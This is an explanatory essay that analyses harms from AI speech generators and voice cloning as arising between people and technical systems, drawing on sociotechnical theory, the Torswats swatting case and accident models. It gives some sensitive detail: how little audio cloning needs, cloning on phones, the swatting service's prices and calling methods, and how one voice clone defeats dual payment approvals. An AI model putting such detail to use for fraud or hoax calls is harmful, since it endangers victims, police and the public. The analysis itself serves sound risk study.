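# Speech generators as sociotechnical systems: how harm arises between people and machines, and where to intervene

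## Speech generators and the claim about their harms

A speech generator is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces synthetic human speech from written text, a recording of someone talking, or both. Many can imitate a particular person's voice. Publishers use them to narrate audiobooks, and companies use them on customer-service lines. People who have lost their speech to illness use them to talk in a voice close to their old one. Fraudsters have used them to call grandparents in the voice of a grandchild who has supposedly just had an accident.

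An explanation of such a call can focus on the software that made the voice, or it can include everyone and everything involved, up to the bank transfer. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) took the wider view in *Not My Voice!*. Drawing on 35 reported incidents, they argued that the harms of speech generators arise from interactions between people and technical systems, and that preventing these harms requires understanding those interactions.

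### How a speech generator works

A simple speech generator reads text aloud in two steps. First, a text analysis module turns the written words into a description of their pronunciation, intonation, rhythm and emphasis. For example, "read" has a different vowel in "I read it yesterday" than in "I will read it". A synthesis algorithm then turns that description into a waveform, the pattern of air pressure that a loudspeaker reproduces.

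Neural networks have since taken over most of this work. In the design that Hutiri and colleagues describe as dominant in 2024, an acoustic model predicts acoustic features from letters or phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). The features are often a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band carries over time. A vocoder then turns the features into a waveform. End-to-end models combine the acoustic model and the vocoder in a single network that converts characters or phonemes directly to sound.

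Many newer systems use a design similar to that of chatbots. A codec compresses speech into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, a language model learns to predict the next code much as a text model predicts the next word, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two versions of this. The first produces 12.5 sets of codes a second, each covering 80 milliseconds. The first code in a set carries mostly what the voice is saying, the other fifteen carry acoustic detail, and a small decoder can turn each set into sound immediately. The second version predicts 25 single codes a second, converts them into a spectrogram and still uses a vocoder to turn that into sound. It is slower to start because it needs some of the codes that come next before it can produce the current sound. With the smaller Qwen model, the first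 sound took 138 milliseconds in this version and 97 in the other.

To imitate someone, the system needs a short recording of that person's voice. It can convert the recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, or treat the recording itself as the opening of a sequence to continue. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that accepts either. Its embedding has only 192 numbers, yet it gave closer likenesses than the raw recording did. Neither method requires retraining, because the model has already learned from a huge stock of speech how voices differ, and the recording only specifies which voice to produce. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning.

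Hutiri and colleagues classify speech generation tasks by their inputs. A primary prompt supplies the words, and some tasks also have a secondary prompt that supplies the voice or manner of speaking.

| Task | Source of the words | Source of the voice | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | Written text | A stock voice in the model | The text in a generic voice |
| Voice cloning | Written text | A recording of a particular person | The text in that person's voice |
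| Voice conversion | Speech | A recording of someone else, or a written instruction | The same words in another voice, accent or emotion |
| Speech-to-speech translation | Speech in one language | The same speech | The same content in another language, in the speaker's voice |

Cloning and conversion are easy to confuse because both can copy a person's voice. Cloning works from text that someone types or a program supplies, so nobody has to speak the words and there is no natural limit on the output. Conversion needs a performer, whose timing and feeling can carry over into the result.

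Live voice assistants fit the table badly. They take a person's spoken question as input, rather than a script, and answer aloud in words that no human wrote.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

At the start of the century, engineers often needed hours of recordings to build a synthetic voice for a patient. By 2023 Microsoft researchers could work from three seconds, and *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* gives the same figure. The minimum has hardly changed since 2023, but the providers of cloning from short clips and the terms they set have. The Qwen team released its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them free of charge. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, says its v4 model of September 2026 needs 10 seconds, according to Infobae's *La IA solo necesita 10 segundos de audio para clonar la voz* (2026). Google asks for 30 seconds and a consent check, as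 Constantin (2026) reported the same month in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*.

A good likeness takes a longer recording than the minimum. *Alania-2* (2026) reports tests of a Turkish system by its developers, using four speakers, three texts and three runs of each. The similarity between clone and original rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. Longer recordings gave worse results, with the character error rate, a measure of garbled text, reaching 0.47 at 60 seconds and 0.90 at two minutes. When the background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, the model skipped between 29 and 49 percent of the words. This is a small test of one system, but it suggests some caution about headline claims that anyone's voice can be cloned from a few seconds of any recording.

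Speed has improved more clearly. ElevenLabs' undated announcement, *Turbo v2 is here!*, gave a delay of about 400 milliseconds for the company's fastest model at the time. Clark and colleagues report 85 milliseconds to the first sound on a data-centre processor, under 450 on a laptop and under 800 on a phone. The comparison is rough because developers do not all count the same delays. The phone result is probably more important, because it means a person can clone a voice without sending anything to a vendor's server.

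Running locally also seems to sacrifice little quality. In a test on clean recordings in four languages, Clark and colleagues scored their free model at 83.1 out of 100 for similarity to the target voice, against 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4. ElevenLabs made fewer word errors, and the gap widened on recordings made outside a studio. Clark and colleagues had also tuned their model largely against the scoring software they later used to test it, which may have inflated its results.

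Google charges $20 per million audio tokens for its Gemini 3.1 Flash text-to-speech model, and half that for batch jobs, according to The Decoder. VoiceRadar's *Google ships Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 200 audio tags* (2026) calculates that the standard rate is about three cents a minute at 25 tokens per second, or $1.80 an hour. Publishers Weekly reports that a typical audiobook costs $100 to $200 on ElevenLabs' self-directed service, where authors can clone voices. Users of open models pay only for the computer that runs them.

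The largest change may be in how speech generators handle conversation. ElevenLabs used to rely on separate models to transcribe the caller, compose an answer and speak it. In October 2026 the company replaced them with a single speech-to-speech model, which answers in 470 milliseconds in its larger version. Its rivals took between 810 milliseconds and 1.14 seconds in the comparison published in Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis*. Live translation has developed in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* describes an OpenAI model that translates from more than 70 languages into 13 while the speaker is still talking. Research on live voice conversion also continues, and *X-VC* (2026) studies how to do it without training on the target speaker. A system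 that replies within half a second lets a fraudster respond to unexpected questions, which a prepared clip can't do.

### Harm, hazard and risk

None of these figures measures a harm. Hutiri and colleagues use an international engineering standard's definitions, which distinguish three things that people conflate in ordinary speech.

A harm is a negative outcome that involves loss or damage to people, as when a grandmother sends her savings to a caller who sounded like her grandson. A hazard is a source or situation with the potential for harm, such as a bank letting customers log in by voice when strangers can copy voices. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm for someone exposed to a hazard. For a customer of that bank, it includes how likely a thief is to get into the account and how much money is in it.

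Journalists have cloned their own voices to show how weak voice logins can be. Nobody lost money, so they demonstrated a hazard without causing a harm. A faster or more faithful clone is also not a harm in itself. It may well increase a hazard, but assessing the risk requires knowing who is exposed and to what.

### What the 2024 claim says

Hutiri and colleagues make the claim in two sentences of the introduction to *Not My Voice!*. They write that the risks and harms of speech generators are "not merely features or failures of the technology", and they place speech generators inside complex sociotechnical systems "whose (mis)behaviour arises from interactions between networks of human actors and ...". For this idea of a system they cite a 2009 article by Hans de Bruijn and Paulien Herder.

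The claim attributes misbehaviour to the sociotechnical system as a whole. The speech generator is one part of that system and may be working exactly as its developers intended. A reader could easily miss this in *Not My Voice!* (2024), a summary on the website of Sony AI, where the three researchers worked, because the quotation there stops before the clause about misbehaviour. The brackets in "(mis)behaviour" also imply that good and bad outcomes have the same kind of origin, so a system can do harm without any special broken part.

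"Features or failures" covers two ways technology might be to blame. A voice clone that passes for its owner at a voice login is a feature, because the product is meant to sound like its owner. A model that drops a "not" from a sentence has failed. The authors use "merely" to allow for both while denying that either fully explains the harm.

The claim implies that the speech model contributes to harm, though how large a part it plays is less clear. The word "merely" would be unnecessary if the technology contributed nothing, and technical subsystems are among the things that interact. Hutiri and colleagues also write that speech generators create some harms and make others worse. They call for tests of model outputs and suggest that developers might release models with only one default voice. They do not count AI systems as responsible entities, because they do not assign intent to current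 systems. But that concerns who should answer for a harm, and a system can help cause harm without being responsible for it, as a worn brake can cause a crash.

A more modest interpretation is that the model is one cause among several. The text plainly supports at least this much. Hutiri and colleagues borrow the term "pathway to harm" from environmental risk assessment, where it means the causal chain of events behind a harm, and they include the speech generator in the chain. The weakness of this interpretation is that almost anybody would agree with it. People who test models for a living already know that a telephone fraud needs a thief, a telephone line and a victim with money. The interpretation also allows the model's share of the harm to be fixed, in which case a laboratory could measure it once and apply the figure everywhere.

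The word "interactions" suggests a stronger claim, that the effect of the model depends on its surroundings. The same voice clone, speaking the same sentence equally well, can help its owner produce a podcast or help a thief get through a bank's voice login. The model therefore has no fixed share of the harm to measure. *Not My Voice!* opens with two examples that fit this claim. One is swatting, in which an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to make a false report that sends armed police to a school or a private home. The other is a set of social media videos in which murdered children appear to describe their own deaths. Hutiri and colleagues point out that the same type of speech generator was used for both, though the two harms have very little in common.

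The paper supports this dependence on surroundings best, but it also sets a limit on it. It distinguishes testable harms, which evaluators can measure from a model's outputs, from non-testable ones such as financial loss or the abuse of public services. It therefore accepts that evaluators can catch some harms by testing the model. Its example of a testable harm is a person receiving dangerous or false information from a model. The example is slightly odd because it comes from research on large language models and does not appear in the paper's own list of harms from speech incidents. The paper leaves the question of which properties of a speech generator evaluators can and should test to further research.

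The rival view is that examining the model alone is enough to find and fix harm. An evaluator prompts the model and scores its output. If the model has a defect or a dangerous ability, the developer retrains it, filters it or holds it back. Few people would defend this view as a theory, but as a working habit it is often sensible, since developers control the model, can test it before release and can repeat the test on the next version. Among the earlier studies that Hutiri and colleagues review, those that trace AI incidents to technical failures or to flaws in design and implementation come closest to this view.

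The habit of judging a model by its outputs runs into difficulty with speech generators. Clark and colleagues assembled a test of more than 74,000 utterances that scores word errors, likeness to the target voice and naturalness. A model that scores high for likeness is useful both to an audiobook narrator who wants a copy of her own voice and to someone who wants to copy it without asking her. This is not a flaw in the test, which is meant to measure quality. A safety evaluator could also test whether the model will read out a bomb threat or clone a voice without proof of consent. But however many outputs the evaluator samples, they cannot reveal whether a bank still accepts a voice as a password, or whether a police dispatcher calls back before sending officers to the door.

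## What a sociotechnical system is

Hutiri and colleagues took their idea of a system from research on infrastructure, but the word "sociotechnical" is older and comes from studies of industrial work. *Sociotechnical approaches to the study of Information Systems* (Sawyer and Jarrahi, 2013) traces it to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which opened in London in 1946 to use social science and psychology to help society recover from the war. Later writers usually treat Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 study of British coal mines as the start of the field. Small teams of miners had once done the whole job of getting coal from a short stretch of the face. The mechanised longwall method replaced them with much larger groups that worked a long face in successive shifts, each with its own specialised task. The machines could cut and move coal, but when one shift fell behind, the next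 could not do its job, and the small teams that used to absorb such problems were gone.

The Tavistock remedy was joint optimisation. Taxén's *Reviving the Individual in Sociotechnical Systems Thinking* summarises the mainstream version, in which a workplace has a technical subsystem and a social one, and designers should shape the two together to get the best performance from the whole. Choosing the best machine first and then fitting the jobs around it can give a worse result. Taxén also complains that it is far from clear how to define the two subsystems.

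Other researchers apply the term to much larger systems. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, use it for civil aviation and warn readers not to confuse their meaning with the older theory about the organisation of labour. Aircraft, runways and booking software need pilots, air-traffic controllers, licensing bodies, insurers and laws. Without these, it is hard to say what makes a runway and a booking program parts of one system. Kroes and colleagues name as a forerunner the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, who described power networks as webs of equipment, organisations, science, legislation and natural resources.

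The change of scale matters because a mine's managers could, in principle, redesign both the machinery and the shifts. Nobody can redesign all of civil aviation, or all the voice software, telephone networks and police procedures involved in a hoax call.

### The system perspective and the actor perspective

Hutiri and colleagues cite *System and Actor Perspectives on Sociotechnical Systems* (De Bruijn and Herder, 2009), which defines sociotechnical systems as ones that involve both complex physical and technical systems and networks of interdependent actors. De Bruijn and Herder argue that analysts need to look at such a system in two separate ways, and their main example is a scheme to heat homes with waste heat from a factory.

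An engineer planning to heat homes with waste heat from a chemical factory would start with supply and demand. A continuous chemical process gives off heat at a fairly constant rate, while homes need more in winter and less at night. The engineer must choose between steam and water, size the pipes and pumping stations, and estimate how much heat escapes on the way. The scheme could still fail even if all of this is right. The factory's operators do not want a heating network to dictate when they run the plant. Residents and the local authority want heat on cold days, whatever the factory is making. Energy companies have a new competitor and may appeal to the rules of the energy market, and consumers may insist on choosing their own supplier.

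The system perspective covers the engineer's part of this. It divides the whole into subsystems, which often have conflicting objectives, so the best way to run the factory is probably not the best way to run the heating network. The subsystems depend on one another in different ways. They may exchange one thing, such as information, or several. Effects may be proportionate to their causes or far larger. One subsystem may need another's output before it can start, as a packaging line needs a delivery, or it may work in parallel as a backup. Subsystems can also respond in step or out of step, and if they are out of step, someone may have to coordinate them.

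Feedback is the link between subsystems that most often makes a simple analysis fail. A change in one subsystem passes through others and affects the first again, which can weaken the change, strengthen it or make the whole system unstable. In De Bruijn and Herder's second example, such effects could undermine a government plan to replace disposable jam jars with refillable ones. Refillable jars leave less glass for the public bottle banks, and some banks close because they no longer cover their costs. People then have further to go and return less of their other glass, so a plan meant to reduce waste could end up harming the region's environmental performance.

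When a system has enough links of this sort, analysts can no longer trace them all. De Bruijn and Herder call such a system complex and say it shows emergence, meaning behaviour that is unexpected or that nobody explicitly intended. They acknowledge that the notion is controversial. They define emergence by what people expected, whereas safety engineers define it by how the parts interact. They add that any system can be a subsystem of a larger one, and that an analyst may sometimes treat a subsystem as a black box, recording what it does without knowing how.

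The actor perspective starts from people and organisations whose different interests lead them to see the facts differently. Each controls something the others need, such as money, knowledge, authority or goodwill. Actor A may depend on B, B on C, and C on A, so no two of them can settle the matter alone. Perhaps none of them can see the whole pattern of dependence.

The same organisations also meet over other issues, which produces what de Bruijn and Herder call networks of networks. A company that loses the argument about jam jars might get a better deal on waste heat as compensation. Someone who studied only the heating negotiations would find that result hard to explain. Actors also join and leave, and newcomers change what is being discussed. A packaging firm that had stayed out of the debate about waste might join to raise a safety issue, which would add safety to the dispute.

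Orderly planning works badly in this situation. If one party learns that another intends to reach a decision by 1 September, it has a good reason to stall. Research becomes part of the dispute too, because producers and environmentalists can each find fault with the other's data, methods and choice of what to count.

For de Bruijn and Herder, the main difference between the perspectives is that actors, unlike machine parts, are reflective. They learn and use what they learn to serve their own interests. They may spread misinformation, hide their aims or block one decision to gain something on another. They also learn to get around other people's measures, so any strategy works only for a time. De Bruijn and Herder call this the "Law of Decreasing Effectiveness".

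### Why the two call for different models and interventions

A model of a technical system lists its subsystems, their inputs and outputs, what each is for, how well each performs and how they are connected. Other experts can test the model, and it holds until new evidence contradicts it. A model of an actor network lists the actors and their resources, positions, interests, strategies and relationships. These actors can read the model and may change their behavior in response.

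An organisation that is indifferent to a proposal may tell a modeller that it fiercely opposes it, because the proposer may then offer it something for its support. Another actor may see from the finished model that its rival depends on a third party, and try to befriend that party. Others may refuse to take part because a clear account of their position would weaken it. Analysis and intervention are therefore hard to separate in a network, and a model remains valid only as long as the actors accept it.

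The perspectives also lead to different kinds of design. Substantive design, which belongs to the system perspective, determines what a system must do, what constraints it faces and which possible arrangement is best. De Bruijn and Herder warn that users may "distort" a complex system by using it in ways its designers did not intend, and that this becomes more likely with more actors.

Process design belongs to the actor perspective and sets the rules by which actors reach a decision. De Bruijn and Herder think it is necessary because no actor in a network can command the others, and expert findings will not settle a dispute when every finding can be challenged. Good rules give every actor a fair chance to pursue its interests and protect what is essential to it, such as a manufacturer's trade secrets. They also give actors incentives to make progress, for example by letting a majority decide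 some questions, and the result has to withstand expert scrutiny. Actors will accept such rules only once enough of them have found that continued conflict is worse for them than following the rules.

Real problems need both perspectives, and de Bruijn and Herder consider two attempts to merge them. In serious gaming, people play the actors inside a simulated technical environment, but each game produces only one of many possible outcomes. Agent-based models represent both people and equipment as small units that follow rules. The units can learn to some extent, though de Bruijn and Herder did not expect them to match human intelligence.

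De Bruijn and Herder conclude that both methods sacrifice part of one perspective to accommodate the other. An engineering model leaves actors little room to learn or scheme, and an account of interests and bargaining is too imprecise to describe a heating network. They see the two perspectives as competing and think full integration would lose the benefit of that competition, so they want designers to keep switching between them.

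In the heating case, this meant appointing a process manager to bring the parties together and using thermodynamic models for the equipment and pipe layout. The final design included a contract in which public and private partners shared the financial risk. The case is a sensible illustration, but it cannot show on its own that switching works better than a merged model. De Bruijn and Herder do not compare projects that tried each approach, so their conclusion is best read as a reasoned judgement.

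### A swatting service seen from both sides

*Not My Voice!* opens with swatting, or hoax emergency calls, and one case has an unusually full public record. In April 2023, Vice reported that someone called Torswats on the messaging app Telegram was selling such calls. Torswats charged $75 to close a school and $50 for an "extreme swatting", in which police would supposedly handcuff the victim and search the house. Repeat customers got discounts, and payment was in cryptocurrency. The Telegram channel held at least 35 recordings of calls, and all but two appeared to use a synthetic voice.

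In one of them, from February 2023, a man who sounded panicked told a police operator that he had placed explosives in a school. When the operator asked him to repeat himself, he said the same sentence again and gave the name and address of Hempstead High School in Dubuque, Iowa. The school went into lockdown, and police searched it and found nothing.

Viewed as a system, the service is a sequence of subsystems. Customers ordered through Telegram and paid over a cryptocurrency network. A speech program turned text into speech, a telephone connection carried it to an emergency line, and the operator's report set off a police dispatch and a school's lockdown procedure. How Torswats connected to the telephone network is unclear. Michigan Public (2023) reported that school hoaxers often use free or cheap internet calling apps, which ask for little information at sign-up.

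This case shows several of de Bruijn and Herder's forms of dependence. Most links are sequential, since police cannot be sent until the call centre has an address. There is feedback, because the operator's questions reached Torswats, who seemed able to change the voice's lines in near real time. The response was far out of proportion to the input, since a few sentences were enough to shut a school. Emergency call handling also has conflicting objectives, because checking a report delays help if the report is true.

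This explains how a hoax turned into a police operation, but not why anyone would start the sequence or why nobody stopped it. Explaining that requires looking at the actors involved. Some of the motives and knowledge in this table are on record, and the rest are inferred from people's roles.

| Actor | What they wanted | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Torswats | Money, amusement and a large armed response | That the report was false, but not how the officers would behave on arrival |
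| The customer | Trouble for a chosen target | That the threat was a hoax |
| The emergency operator | A location, and help on its way quickly | What the voice said |
| Police officers | To stop an attack and stay alive | What the dispatcher told them |
| Pupils, staff and residents | To be safe | Probably nothing until the lockdown or the knock on the door |
| The maker of the speech program | Unknown, as nobody has identified the program | Probably nothing about the calls |

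Only the people who wanted the police to believe the report knew it was false. The operator and the officers had good reason to act on what they had heard. This difference in knowledge also helps with Hutiri and colleagues' question of whether deceived police officers are responsible for the harm or affected by it. *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, includes a university police department among those harmed. An FBI spokesman told Vice that swatting endangers officers because startled residents may try to defend themselves. But the officers also enter the house with guns. A list of actors can include them in both roles, along with what they knew.

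### What the court record adds

The investigation took more than a year. WIRED's *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen*, which draws on the Florida arrest records, describes how the FBI found the Telegram account while investigating threats to a school in Washington State in October 2022. A private investigator working for targeted streamers posed as a customer and monitored his own network traffic during the chat, which gave him an internet address and a username that the police did not have. Records from Google and Discord then led the FBI to a home in Lancaster, California. Agents seized phones and computers in July 2023, and police arrested 17-year-old Alan Filion in January 2024.

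The charging document, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), lists "Torswats" among Filion's six aliases. He pleaded guilty, and in February 2025 a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, he had made more than 375 swatting and threat calls, for profit and recreation.

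Neither that press release nor the US Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Filion* (2025), mentions synthetic voices. The closest thing to a link in the arrest records is a search for "Text to speech for phone call", which WIRED reports was made by someone using accounts connected to Filion. The search suggests an interest in the method, but does not identify the program or the calls in which he used it. The Hempstead call is not among the four threats to which he pleaded guilty, and prosecutors said there were too many calls to charge them all.

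The evidence for synthetic voices therefore comes mainly from Vice's reporters, who listened to the recordings, and from a Dubuque police spokesman, who confirmed to them that the calls about Hempstead used "an automated or synthesized voice". This is good evidence that a machine spoke in at least some of the calls, but not that the machine was an AI system. Vice could not tell whether the voice came from AI or from other speech synthesis software, and the AI Incident Database does not name the tool. This standard example of harm from AI speech might have involved an ordinary text-to-speech program of a kind that existed long before voice cloning.

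The synthetic voice may also have been unnecessary to the service. Shortly before the Vice article appeared, Torswats posted a recording and claimed that he had used his own voice for the first time in a long while. Vice could not verify this, but the voice did not sound synthetic and the next recording began with much the same script. A synthetic voice probably made it easier to place many calls and reduced the owner's risk by keeping his own voice out of the evidence.

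### Actors who do not need agreement

The 2009 theory fits hoaxers less well than it fits factories. In the heating and jam-jar cases, the actors quarrel but need one another's cooperation, so they have a reason to bargain. Torswats also depended on other people, since he needed an operator to believe him and officers to respond. But he didn't need them to agree to anything, and his plan would have failed if they had understood it. Michigan Public notes that hoax callers who threaten schools make no demands, so there is nothing to negotiate.

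Process design is therefore useless against the hoaxer himself, because nobody will offer him a fair chance to realise his interests. The case also counts against de Bruijn and Herder's view that command is impossible in a network. The FBI had subpoenas and a search warrant, and a court could send Filion to prison. But command relied on cooperation, including a tip from a private investigator and help from police forces in several states. The cooperative part of the theory describes the people trying to stop the calls quite well. Telephone companies, voice vendors, schools and police forces have different interests, and each controls something the others need.

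Hutiri and colleagues describe the actors in sociotechnical systems as "independent", whereas de Bruijn and Herder call them "interdependent". "Independent" describes fraudsters and hoaxers better. But de Bruijn and Herder expected actors to reach a settlement because they depend on one another, so their advice on intervention does not automatically apply to independent actors.

Strategic behaviour, on the other hand, applies to the swatting case at least as well as to jam jars. After the Vice article, Torswats deleted his recordings and announced a break of at least a month. On 12 May he threatened a mosque in Florida. Prosecutors date his last call to about January 2024, nearly six months after the FBI took his phones and computers. An opponent like this will also read what experts publish about recognising hoax calls, so the problem of actors responding to the model is worse here than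 among jam manufacturers.

The definition of emergence also needs adjusting. It is simpler to call an outcome emergent when it comes from the interaction of a system's parts, and to ask separately who intended it. Filion boasted online that he could usually get police to drag families out of their homes in handcuffs. That outcome came from the interaction of a caller, a telephone network and a police force. Defining emergence as behaviour that nobody intended would exclude it, because Filion intended it, even though the designers of the emergency line did not.

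### Who decides what is inside the system

The list of subsystems above includes the call centre but leaves out the gun laws that make American police expect an armed suspect. Someone has to decide where the system ends, a problem that Kroes and colleagues treat as inherited from systems theory. They propose that a system includes anything that is necessary for its intended function and that someone could design. By this test, civil aviation includes pilots and licensing rules.

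The test is awkward to apply to swatting because the result depends on whose intention counts. If the function is to get help to people in danger, the operator, the telephone network and the police are inside the system, while the hoaxer and his speech program are disturbances from the environment. If the function is to send armed police to a customer's enemy, the hoaxer, his payment system and the police are inside, and the speech program is inside only if the hoaxer could not manage without it. For the company that made the program, the function may be to read text aloud, in which case the police are outside the system.

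Kroes and colleagues recognise the weakness. Large systems have many stakeholders who differ over what the system is for, and usually none of them can impose their view on the others. People inside the system also keep redesigning it, as Torswats did when he turned an emergency line into a product. Even for a single tool, Kroes and colleagues doubt that physical structure alone can determine its proper function. If someone breaks a screwdriver by using it as a chisel, we can call this misuse only by referring to the intentions of designers or users, and perhaps to social convention. The same question of what determines proper function arises when a speech generator reads out a bomb threat.

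Kroes and colleagues advise caution about setting the system's boundary by practical convenience, because what is convenient tends to follow the existing division of labour. A speech laboratory will naturally draw the boundary around its model, since that is the part it can change. De Bruijn and Herder add that actors with something at stake will contest the boundary. A voice vendor would benefit from an analysis focused on how operators check calls, while a police force would benefit from one focused on how vendors release software.

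A study of harm can replace the intended function in the test with the harm itself. The system then includes whatever contributed to the harm and someone could change. This includes the speech program, the calling app, the operator's procedure and the officers' conduct, regardless of their intended purposes. It can also include gun laws, if the analyst is asking what legislators might do. The boundary still depends on a choice, so an analyst should say which harm and which possible changes determined it.

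### People and things

Some theorists would object to listing subsystems and actors separately. Actor-network theory, developed by Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, describes people and things in the same terms, as members of a network that affect one another. On this view, the synthetic voice counts as an actor as much as the caller does, because it hid his identity and delivered the same panicked performance repeatedly. Sawyer and Jarrahi similarly argue that people and technologies shape each other and that both may have some ability to act. They advise researchers not to decide beforehand whether the social or the technical side matters more.

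That advice is useful in a field where some people blame the software for everything and others blame only the criminal. But Kroes and colleagues argue that treating people and equipment as similar nodes hinders modelling a sociotechnical system, because they are different kinds of element. Engineers can describe hardware by physical laws and functions, but there is no agreed way to model a person. Even Hughes, who freely mixes the social and the technical in his account of systems, held that only the people in a system are free to act.

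The distinction matters, for example, when a vendor blocks bomb threats. The user may try different wording, another program or his own voice, but the speech program will not look for another way to produce the threats. Analysts who put the program and the user in one category can still record this, but they have to reintroduce the difference between a part that fails and a person who adapts.

A live speech generator that composes its own replies is harder to classify as an actor or a subsystem because, unlike a heating pipe, it adjusts to an operator's questions. For de Bruijn and Herder, however, reflective actors pursue their own interests as well as learning and adjusting. Hutiri and colleagues assign no intent to current AI systems, so in their view even this generator would be a subsystem, and the person who set it to make the call would be an actor.

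## How harm can arise when every part works

An accident can happen in a system with many parts even when none of them has broken. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to analysing hazards, recall a day when rental cars brought the ferries of Washington State to a standstill. A local company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The devices and the ferries all worked as intended, but cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them during the crossing. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and they had to wait until enough tow trucks arrived.

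Two people died in an accident of this kind in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the software allowed it only when the aircraft was on the ground, as indicated by 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The crosswind brought one side down first, and the wheels slid over the water instead of turning. The software operated exactly as its designers intended, but according to Thomas (2018), the wheel brakes were delayed by four seconds and reverse thrust by nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway.

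An engineer who tested the Warsaw aircraft's software alone would have found that it met its specification. That is what safety engineers mean when they say that a part works, but a specification may not suit every situation the part will meet. The 6.3-ton threshold was wrong only for a certain combination of aircraft, wind and water. One could still reasonably call the software faulty, since Airbus's remedy was to lower the threshold to 2 tons. The case also shows that an accident can arise from an interaction even when the easiest remedy is to change a single part. The same could be true of harm from a speech generator.

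### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties make a system prone to them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another with little slack, so nobody has time to work out what is happening and stop it.

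*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains Perrow's word "normal" as meaning that failure is one of the ways the system can behave. Such failure need not be frequent, and the designers would probably have changed the design if they had foreseen it. Perrow was doubtful about adding safety devices because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. Researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records agree with him that accidents emerge from complexity, but disagree about whether extra controls make things worse.

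Payment fraud with a cloned voice fits only half of Perrow's theory. It is tightly coupled, because a bank can move money quickly and a fraudster can leave even less time by setting a deadline. But it is hardly complex in Perrow's sense, since one person calls another, who makes a payment, and anybody can follow the sequence afterwards. If complexity were the main source of danger, such a simple arrangement should be fairly safe.

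### Chains, dominoes and cheese

The older way to explain an accident is as a chain of events. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers can then put a barrier between any two links, such as a coating against corrosion or a wall around the tank. Leveson and Thomas call this model "essentially equivalent" to a row of falling dominoes and to the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

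The failure probabilities of barriers in these models can be multiplied only if the barriers fail independently. If two independent barriers each let one error in a hundred through, both will fail together once in ten thousand times, but a shared cause can make joint failure much more likely. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft also had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction that made the system necessary also shut down the unit that powered its valves.

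Payment checks can fail in the same way. A firm might require two employees to approve every transfer, intending them as separate safeguards. If both rely on recognising the boss's voice, one good voice clone fools them both.

Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random, when in practice risk depends on how the system is built. This is a little unfair to James Reason, who developed the model and wrote at length about the holes that managers create years before an accident. The criticism applies better to people who use his model to justify multiplying the failure probabilities of each layer as if they were independent.

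The standard formula for risk can miss harm that arises when every part works. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) applies this formula, R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, which lists each accident scenario s with its likelihood f and consequences c, to an AI system that warns operators when leaking hydrogen is about to reach a flammable concentration. An engineer who adds software to monitor the AI system, and more software to check its inputs, will usually calculate a lower risk, because the formula emphasises component failures and makes it easy to overlook how operators and their organisation will respond to the new software. Flehmig and colleagues therefore multiply the whole expression by a number between 0 and 2 that represents how well people, technology and organisation fit together, with values above 1 raising the risk. Their criticism of the formula is more convincing than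 their correction, because a single number does not identify which interaction to change.

Causal chains are still useful for describing what happened. Hutiri and colleagues' "pathway to harm" is one, although its links do not have to be failures. But a chain from voice clone to call to payment doesn't explain why a voice was enough to release the money.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposes treating safety as a control problem. In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe when something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, which she calls safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a reactor must stay below a certain value. A loss follows when nothing enforces the constraint. A broken valve can cause this, so the model includes the older explanation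 of accidents as chains of failures as a special case.

Enforcement works through control loops. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its current picture of the process's state. If that picture is wrong, a competent controller can take a dangerous action for good reasons.

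*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates this with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets. They warmed the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. When the liquid level rose too high, an automatic system closed the route to the flare, the outlet where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

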